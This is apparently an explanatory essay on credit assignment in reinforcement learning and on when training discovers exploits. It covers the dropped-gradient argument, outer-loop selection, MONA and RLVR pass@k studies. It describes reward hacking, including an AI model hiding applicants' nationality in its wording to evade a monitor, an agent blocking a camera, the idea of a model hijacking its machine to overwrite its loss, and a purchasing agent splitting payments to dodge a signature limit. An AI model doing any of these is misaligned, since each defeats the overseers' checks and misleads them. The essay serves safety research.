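Suppose some of a model's parameters slant its answer to question 1. The slant adds 0.1 to the loss on that question, but it also changes what question 2 will be and reduces the loss there by 1. The gradient treats question 2 as fixed, so if these parameters play no part in answering it, the gradient of its loss with respect to them is zero. Only the loss on question 1 contributes to their gradient, so training weakens the slant even though the slant lowers the total loss by 0.9.

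This could fail by chance, if the parameters that slant the first answer also happen to produce a good answer to the easier second question. The gradient on question 2 would then strengthen them. Demski thinks this situation is fragile, because other parts of the network could learn to answer the easy question just as well without adding loss on question 1. As they improve, less loss remains on question 2, so the push that sustains the slant weakens and may no longer outweigh the opposing push from question 1. He calls these other parts parasites, though they would tend to break up an exploit, unlike the parasites in Holland's classifier systems, which exploited the payment scheme.

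A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that learning algorithms treat their data points as independent and so cannot represent one answer's effect on the next question. Demski replied that his argument also applies without that assumption. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those that predict well. Suppose the leading hypothesis loses some accuracy by making manipulative predictions. A minor hypothesis can predict the resulting easy-to-predict data without that loss. It gains weight until the manipulative hypothesis has too little influence to manipulate anything.

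Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments. A gradient treats the label and the loss as constants or formulas, but both are stored in a computer that the model's output might affect. Training could produce a model that plans how to get a low number into the memory location that holds the loss. Such a model would answer a wide range of questions well, since good answers normally produce a low number. But once it understood the computer well enough, it could output a string that triggers a bug in the program reading its answers, take over the machine and overwrite the loss. Doing so would lower the number for the current question, so the model could have reason to do it even without any incentive to influence later questions.

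Another commenter thought this unlikely because models should acquire goals that are simpler to specify, much as evolution made animals averse to pain rather than concerned with spreading their DNA. Dai replied that if training were varied enough, the simpler goals would score worse than caring directly about the stored loss. Demski accepted that ignoring later questions is a weaker property than never changing the world to fit one's answers. The disagreement is about which goals training tends to produce, which the theory of the dropped term doesn't settle.

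### An outer loop can restore the missing term

Developers often run several training processes at once and keep the most successful models. This selection forms an outer loop around the gradient steps, and it may respond to a model's effects on the data when the gradient steps do not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this in small artificial environments. The paper calls an incentive present whenever some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not come to favour that behaviour even with unlimited training.

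Their supervised test has no inputs and two numbers to predict. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the loss later.

Their second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

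| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its present reward, so they intended it to defect and counted cooperation as failure. A system that cooperates has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its own future data.

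Ordinary gradient training almost never failed either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often failed, though the loss and rewards had not changed. Replacing learners more often also increased failures.

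Part of the explanation is that the outer loop compares learners after several steps, when earlier cooperation has raised their rewards. A policy-gradient outer loop produced cooperation only if it added up rewards over more than one step. But population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was picking up a correlation between cooperation and reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward now.

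Q-learning, which has no outer loop, sometimes failed in the same way. It keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs it went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though it counted only immediate rewards. Its estimates gave extra weight to cooperation that followed cooperation and defection that followed defection, which sometimes made the two actions look about equally good. In Pearl's terms, the algorithm treated the reward observed alongside an action as the reward the action caused.

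Selection among models doesn't always favour this kind of investment. If all the competing models share the same data, those that don't invest benefit as much as those that do. In these tests, however, each learner had its own copy of the environment, so it received the benefits of its own investment. The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies so that the benefits go to the next learner instead. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

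Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made users more interested in similar articles, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones, but less change below it. Context swapping didn't work here.

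These effects were built into the simulation, so it provides little evidence of how large they would be in a real news service. It does show that checking the gradient calculation alone doesn't reveal what a whole training process favours. A company that trains ten recommenders and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is running an outer loop by hand.

### Cutting credit between steps on purpose

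Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for later rewards, so it can teach an agent to change its own future situation. That is necessary for any task where early actions matter, but it also lets training reach exploits that prepare the ground in one step and collect the reward in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this credit deliberately. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $i$, the two methods train the agent to maximise:

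$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The approval $a_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An agent can still learn a long plan under MONA, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea before seeing how it turns out.

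The researchers call an exploit multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary. They compared the two methods in three environments, with the same rewards for both. In two of them, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. This model earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both models tried the exploit during training, so the difference came from what training reinforced.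 The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes this an unusual starting point.

The second environment was a loan decision. The model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model given ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and was almost never penalised. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers switched the nationality and kept everything else the same, its performance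 fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by the switch and scored about as well as was possible without nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The model still used the hidden code, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality. Its starting habits seem to have had more influence than the monitor on which exploit it found.

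In the third environment, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get reward for both boxes. The agent learned to do this when trained with a long enough horizon, but not with a horizon of one step. In a further run, MONA removed the behaviour from a policy that already blocked the camera.

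Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their causal model of training, MONA gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval its current action gets. If the purchasing agent's reassuring wording led the manager to stop reading requests three months later, MONA would give the wording no credit for that effect. But if the manager also provided the approval, and the wording made each request look more useful than it was, training would still reinforce the wording.

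The approval also has to come from a forecast, because real outcomes would restore the dropped credit. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The hidden code returned because it affected that decision and so raised the approval. A prediction market could cause the same problem. If traders noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the exploit without understanding it.

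MONA loses some performance because it cannot teach an agent a good strategy whose early steps look useless to the overseer. One example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first thought was a mistake and understood only after the game. Letting training look a few steps ahead recovers some of this performance, and was necessary for good results in the camera task when approval was noisy, but looking further ahead also made the exploit more likely. MONA does nothing to prevent exploits that take only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected test answers. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

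A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reproduced the camera result and also tried using a trained classifier to give approval. None of these short runs produced the exploit, but the agents also became much worse at the task. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who co-wrote the MONA paper, still describe MONA as an alternative to improving the overseer, though their team now puts most of its oversight effort into having AI systems debate each other.

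Most work on credit assignment aims to extend it over more steps. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites language-model agents that take about 64 turns to fix one software problem, and reviews methods for identifying which turns contributed to the final reward. Better methods should help agents learn long tasks, but would also make it easier for training to reinforce the early steps of an exploit that the agent has completed.

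## Learning only from actions that were tried

In reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback only on the actions it takes, not on what other actions would have earned. Training therefore can't reinforce an exploit until the agent has carried it out, or at least some part of it that earns reward.

### The gradient gap

Suppose a model gives a photograph a 20% chance of showing a cat, 50% a dog and 30% a fox, and the label is "cat". The training program can compute the loss for any set of probabilities, so it can calculate that a higher probability for "cat" would lower the loss, even though "dog" was the model's best guess. Suppose instead that there is no label, and the model names one animal for a reward. If it names the dog and receives 0, that result doesn't show whether "cat" or "fox" would have earned a reward. A reward of 7 on an unknown scale would be just as ambiguous, because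 7 might be the best result available or the worst.

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. He argues that learning requires an update, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. A system that learns to predict always has an update available, because it can move its predictions towards what it observed. A system that learns to act gets a reward without information about which of its many actions earned it. Even with that information, it would still lack the rewards that the alternatives would have earned, so it couldn't determine whether to take that action more or less often.

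He concluded that learning to act needs two learners. One learns to predict how well things will go, and the other, the policy, takes its gradient from those predictions. This troubled him because the predictor has to be protected from the policy, which could otherwise corrupt the predictions used to evaluate it. He labelled this part of the essay conjectural and noted that evolution needs no predictor because each genome's reproductive success is itself the update.

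After readers brought up policy gradients, Demski conceded that these methods reduce all the problems on his list. A company that earns $100,000 in a quarter may be unable to tell whether its chief executive deserves a bonus, but it can pay the executive a fixed share of earnings every quarter anyway. Some payments will reward bad decisions, but over enough quarters the errors cancel and good decisions are rewarded more than bad ones. The estimate is much noisier, however. Demski also thought the method needed an assumption called ergodicity, roughly that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, though he wasn't sure which assumptions were essential.

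In practice, developers create the repetition by dividing experience into episodes, each a complete attempt at a task, after which the environment resets. A purchasing agent can face the same invoice a million times in a simulator, but not in a real company, which changes after every payment. Demski considers simulators a kind of cheating, because whoever wrote the simulator already had a good model of the environment.

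### Deriving the policy gradient

Let $\tau$ stand for everything that happens in one episode: the situations $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$. Let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward and $P_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of that episode under a policy with parameters $\theta$. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is

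$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla P_\theta(\tau)$$

This sum runs over every possible episode, including all those the agent has never experienced, so the program can't compute it directly. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over episodes, each weighted by how often it happens:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

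The agent can estimate an average of this kind by acting and recording what happens.

It still seems to require the probability of a whole episode, which depends on how the world behaves. That probability is a product of the policy's probability for each action, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the world's probability for each new situation. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. This leaves

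$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The program needs only the rewards and its own formula for the action probabilities, which it can differentiate by backpropagation. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so programs usually credit each action only with the rewards that follow.

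Changing the policy changes which episodes occur, so this estimate includes the effect of actions on later situations, unlike gradient descent on a fixed set of examples.

For example, an agent might have two buttons, where A gives a reward of 10 and B gives a reward of 8. Its only parameter is $p$, the probability that it presses A. The expected reward is $10p + 8(1-p)$, so the true slope is 2. The agent estimates this slope from each press by multiplying the reward by the derivative of the log probability of the button it pressed. That derivative is $1/p$ for A and $-1/(1-p)$ for B. At $p = 0.5$, pressing A gives an estimate of 10 × 2 = 20, and pressing B gives 8 × (−2) = −16. The average is 2, which matches the true slope, but half the estimates have the wrong sign. The agent would need about 8,100 presses to reduce the typical error of the average to a tenth of the true slope.

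### Baselines, critics and COMA

Most of that noise comes from treating every positive reward as a success. Pressing B strengthens B because its reward of 8 is positive, even though A's reward is larger. Subtracting a baseline from each reward fixes this by setting a standard that separates good results from bad ones. With a baseline of 9, pressing A gives (10 − 9) × 2 = 2 and pressing B gives (8 − 9) × (−2) = 2, which is exactly the right slope in both cases.

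Subtracting a baseline $b$ doesn't bias the estimate as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the action taken. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The simplest baseline is the average reward for other attempts at the same task. An appendix to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions used to train language models. RLOO compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for the other answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and only one is correct, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Under GRPO, the correct answer gets a credit of about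 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets a credit of 0.

A critic is a learned baseline that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. In an actor-critic method, the critic's estimates are used to train the policy, which is the actor. If the critic's estimate rises from 4 before an action to 6 after it, the action gets a credit of 2, even if no reward has arrived yet. Programmers call such methods model-free because nothing in them predicts how the world will behave. Demski points out that a critic is still somewhat like a model, since it predicts one important consequence.

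Crediting an action with everything that follows also rewards luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment* (2020) suggests that a model of the environment could separate luck from skill, but notes that complex, partly observed environments are still hard to model.

COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses a similar problem for teams that share one reward. Its name is short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. For a team of two, the credit for the first agent's action $a_1$ is

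$$A_1 = Q(s, a_1, a_2) - \sum_{a'} \pi_1(a' \mid s)\, Q(s, a', a_2)$$

where $Q$ is a critic's estimate of the team's future reward. The second term keeps the colleague's action $a_2$ fixed and averages over everything the first agent might have done. Suppose two clerks handle an invoice, and the critic expects the team to earn 10 if the first clerk checks the total and 8 if not. If that clerk checks half the time, the baseline is 9 and checking earns a credit of 1. Without the baseline, the clerk would get credit for all 10, most of which came from the colleague.

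COMA's baseline supplies the comparison that Demski found missing, but the critic has to learn $Q$ from experience. For an action that neither the agent nor anyone else has tried, $Q$ is extrapolated from other actions and may be badly wrong. The update also multiplies the credit by $\nabla \log \pi$ for the action the agent took, so baselines and critics help the agent learn more from the sampled actions but don't add any actions to the sample. Other methods, including Q-learning, favour the action with the highest estimated value, so they can move towards an untried action, but only if its extrapolated value happens to be the highest.

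### An exploit that takes six steps

Suppose an exploit requires six correct actions in a row, with four choices at each step, and gives a reward of 10 at the end. Any other sequence gives no reward. A policy that chooses at random completes the exploit with probability $(1/4)^6$, or once in 4,096 episodes. A simulator that runs a million episodes a day would produce the first success in about six minutes on average.

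Now suppose earlier training on another task has given the agent a habit. At each step it takes its usual action 97% of the time and each of the other three, including the correct one, 1% of the time. It completes the exploit in an episode with probability $0.01^6 = 10^{-12}$. At a million episodes a day, the first success would take about 2,700 years on average.

The exact gradient still favours the exploit, but only slightly. Suppose the policy assigns a score to each action at each step and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exploit then contributes $10 \times P \times (1 - p)$ to the gradient with respect to a correct action's score, where $P$ is the probability of the whole exploit and $p$ is the probability of that action.

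| Policy | Event that pays | Chance per episode | Contribution to the gradient entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 25% per correct action | Whole exploit pays 10 | 1 in 4,096 | 0.0018 |
| Habitual, 1% per correct action | Whole exploit pays 10 | 1 in $10^{12}$ | $10^{-11}$ |
| Habitual, 1% per correct action | First correct action pays 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

An entry of $10^{-11}$ is an average of almost all zeros and a very rare large value. A run of a billion episodes has a one in a thousand chance of including at least one success. Without one, the estimate contains no information about the exploit, and a better baseline can't add any.

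Even after one lucky success, the agent would rarely repeat the exploit. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, that success would raise the probability of each correct action from 1% to about 6.5%, so the agent would complete the exploit about once in 13 million episodes. Designers often encourage extra randomness so that agents explore. If this raised the probability of each correct action from 1% to 5%, the first success would take 64 million episodes on average, or about two months in the simulator.

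If the first correct action earns its own reward, the agent sees a reward about once in 100 episodes, and at the same learning rate roughly 600 episodes are enough to raise that action's probability from 1% to 90%. If the second action is also rewarded, the agent will soon see that reward about once in 100 episodes too, and training can proceed step by step, much as the staircase targets let a network learn one bit at a time. With all six steps rewarded, a few thousand episodes could be enough. But if only the first step is rewarded, the other five still have a joint probability of $10^{-10}$. The intermediate reward also has to be larger than the reward for the agent's usual action. If the usual action had a reward of 5, a first step with a reward of 1 would become rarer with training.

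The figure of $10^{-12}$ assumes that the policy chooses each step independently. A policy may instead have learned to connect the steps, so that after taking the first it usually takes the rest. Its chance of completing the exploit could then be close to 1%, and training would find the exploit within a few hundred episodes. The chance therefore depends on what the policy has already learned as well as on the number of steps.

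### The CoastRunners boat

In a well-known early exploit, the agent received intermediate rewards throughout. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't directly reward progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

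The loop takes many steering actions, and an agent that had to complete several laps before receiving any points would probably never have found it. But each target gave points as soon as the boat hit it, so an agent that drifted into the lagoon could score before it had learned to circle. It could then earn more points by turning back to hit a target again, and more still by timing the turn better. This path is inferred from the scoring rules, because Clark and Amodei's short account doesn't describe how the behaviour developed. It fits the six-step calculation, with the game itself rewarding the early steps.

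### Do language models learn what they could not already sample?

Modern language models start reinforcement learning with behaviour learned from existing text, rather than random behaviour. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a learned probability distribution. Many developers train them on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they call the model before this training the base model.

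Papers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't, or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already have sampled. The answer bears on whether training can find an exploit that the base model would almost never produce.

Most of the experiments use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that $k$ independent attempts include a success is

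$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A problem with a 1% success rate therefore counts as 0.01 for pass@1 and about 0.92 for pass@256. To reduce noise, researchers usually draw $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. This is the chance that $k$ answers chosen at random from the $n$ include at least one correct answer.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

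Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, giving both the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

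One experiment used GRPO to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tracked the percentage of problems it solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
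| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's success rate for a single attempt on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of those problems it could solve at all fell slightly. But Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms compared, finished about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on both sets.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had missed only one of them. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote.

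Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where a wrong argument sometimes leads to the right number. The researchers read the successful solutions to the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics to check for this. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. A lucky guess is even less likely to succeed in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

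Their explanation is similar to the six-step example. The number of possible texts is enormous, and nearly all samples are texts that the base model was already likely to produce. Other samples are usually nonsense and get no reward, so the model learns to avoid them. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise success at every number of attempts, because it supplied solutions that the base model was unlikely to produce.

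The clearest opposing claim came from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 NVIDIA project. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with extra measures to keep its answers varied. They argued that the decline appears mainly in subjects where the base model was already heavily trained, and that RLVR can extend a model's abilities in other subjects.

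Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released ProRL models question by question. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on ProRL. On mathematics problems, they gave each ProRL model and its base model thousands of attempts per question. The second ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388 questions. The ProRL model also solved 48 that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once.

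When success is rare, some solutions appear or disappear by chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models in the comparison, though for several of them by only a handful of questions.

The results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-colouring problem, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. ProRL's claim holds for some tasks, but these gains are small compared with the losses elsewhere.

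Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute what the losses mean in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that pass@256 has almost no room to improve on any problem the model sometimes solves. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost always solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on such a problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In one run, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fall in the total can also hide new abilities. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, though a larger number became unsolvable.

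Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. There was no success to reinforce, but their formulation gives a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, so failures can push probability away from the answers the model tried. Some of that probability goes to correct answers. The push contains no information about which alternative is right, so it would be a poor way to find a single exploit among a vast number of useless actions.

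With GRPO's group average, even that push disappears when every attempt in a group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a group contributes exactly zero to the reward-driven gradient. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain only failures. Cai, Fang and colleagues found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. They repeated this for three rounds. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied the first successful examples, although the paper's title credits reinforcement learning with the new capacity. A planner could play the same role by proposing actions for training to reinforce.

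A model can also learn a long solution by practising its parts. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations. A model's success rate on these longer problems correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the chain with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the chain succeeds 17% of the time.

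Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because the base model appears unable to solve the problem in 128 attempts. But at 0.24% per attempt, 128 attempts would include a success about 27% of the time, and 2,000 attempts almost always would. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the base model could already solve the problem. Whether or not the capability is new, the arithmetic is worrying for exploits. If ordinary tasks taught the agent in the six-step example to perform each action 70% of the time, it would complete the exploit about once every 8.5 episodes, even though the combination had never been rewarded.

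Two other recent papers support the view that RLVR mostly redistributes probability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, RLVR mainly changes the probabilities of answers that a model already samples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of final outputs but didn't reshape the models' internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), treats the question as unresolved.

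Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so no solution is entirely absent from the base model. A "new" ability is one whose probability has risen from negligible to noticeable, and what counts as negligible depends on the number of attempts. Across the experiments, training taught the model little about a specific solution that never appeared in its samples, unless something else made that solution more likely. Most of the experiments used small open models and problems that the model answers in a single response, so they are weaker evidence about long training runs in which an agent acts over many steps.

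Pass@256 can also understate how easily training finds an exploit. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the model wrote 8 answers to each of 128 problems at each of 450 steps, for a total of 460,800 answers, or about 230 per training problem. The solution to a particular problem had to appear among those 230, but if the program that checks answers had a flaw that could be exploited on every problem, any of the 460,800 answers could reveal it. If the base model exploited such a flaw once in 10,000 answers, 256 attempts at one problem would usually miss it, but the training run would include about 46 answers that exploited it. An exploit with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would still have less than one chance in two million of appearing in the run.

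## A planner's imagined alternatives

A planner could find an exploit without performing it, even one that an agent would perform only once in a trillion episodes. The planner would have to consider the right course of action, and its world model would have to predict the result correctly.

### How a planner chooses

A planner works in four stages:

1. It proposes candidate sequences of actions.
2. It predicts the outcome of each sequence with its world model.
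3. It scores the predicted outcomes.
4. It acts on the sequence with the best score.

In symbols, let $F$ be the world model, $\hat s_t$ the situation it predicts at step $t$, and $U$ the scoring rule. Starting from the present situation $\hat s_0$, the planner looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ with the highest

$$U(\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_T), \qquad \text{where } \hat s_{t+1} = F(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

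If the model predicts several possible outcomes, the planner averages the score over them. Many planners carry out only the first action, observe what happens and plan again, so that prediction errors have less chance to accumulate.

For example, the purchasing agent might have to pay an $1,800 bill when its limit is $1,000. The agent's score is 10 minus the number of days until the payment clears.

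| Imagined alternative | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager to sign | Clears in 3 days | 7 |
| Pay $900 twice today | The bank queries the duplicate; clears in 5 days | 5 |
| Open a second account | Clears in 2 days | 8 |
| Pay $900 today and $900 tomorrow | Clears in 1 day | 9 |

The planner splits the bill over two days, even if it has never split one before. It also considered two other exploits, which left no trace in the company's records. The score depends only on the number of days, so the purpose of the manager's signature doesn't affect it.

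Planners differ mainly in how they come up with candidates. Tree search starts from the current situation, predicts where different actions would lead, and then does the same from each predicted situation. Chess programs can't follow every line of play to the end, so they stop partway and estimate how good the position is, either with a formula or by quickly playing the game out.

Backward induction begins at the last decision. The planner works out the best last action for every situation it might be in by then, uses those answers to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives pseudo-code for an agent that plans this way. The amount of computation depends on the number of distinct situations instead of the number of action sequences, so the method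 needs little computation when many sequences lead to the same few situations.

Other planners sample whole plans. The cross-entropy method draws perhaps a thousand random plans, simulates them, keeps the best few, and draws the next thousand from a distribution fitted to those few. It improves quickly if some plans score better than others. If a plan scores zero until it is completely right, the first thousand will probably all score zero, and the few it keeps will give no information about where to sample next. Sampling plans in imagination therefore has the same weakness as sampling actions in training, although imagined samples may be much easier to generate.

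A planner can also reason backward from a goal, considering only what would lead to it. For a payment to clear without a signature, some account needs an unused limit, which requires a new account, which requires the company to send the bank a form. John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that people rarely generate complete plans and compare them. Someone with a crowded calendar might start planning a grocery trip by looking for free time, since it is scarce and stores are everywhere. Frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests going at the end of the day, and the shopper can choose a store later. Each consideration rules out a huge number of complete plans that the shopper never imagines individually. The candidates in stage 1 can therefore be partial or abstract.

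### Selection, control, maps and territory

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski uses "selection" for processes that can test any candidate, as training does, and "control" for processes that follow a single path, as a missile does. In selection, testing one candidate doesn't change how good the others are. A controller's alternatives are all counterfactual, so even measuring how well it did requires an account of what else could have happened.

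A controller can have a world model without being a planner. Demski suggests that a guided missile may track its target with a simple model but steer by a fixed formula, without comparing alternatives. A planner is a controller with a selection process, or search, inside it. Demski judges the search by whether it finds options that score highly in the model and the controller by whether its actions turn out well in the world, so an excellent search through a bad model can still produce terrible actions.

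Demski wasn't satisfied with any precise version of the distinction between selection and control. In one version, only the end result matters for selection, while control has to perform acceptably throughout. Evolution is a counterexample, because he considers it a clear case of selection even though it acts on organisms as they live.

Wentworth drew the distinction differently in an earlier essay, *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). In his example, someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. With a balance scale, the searcher can compare the rocks directly and keep the best one found so far, which is a search in the territory. The searcher can also weigh every rock, enter the results in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers instead of the rocks, which is a search in a map.

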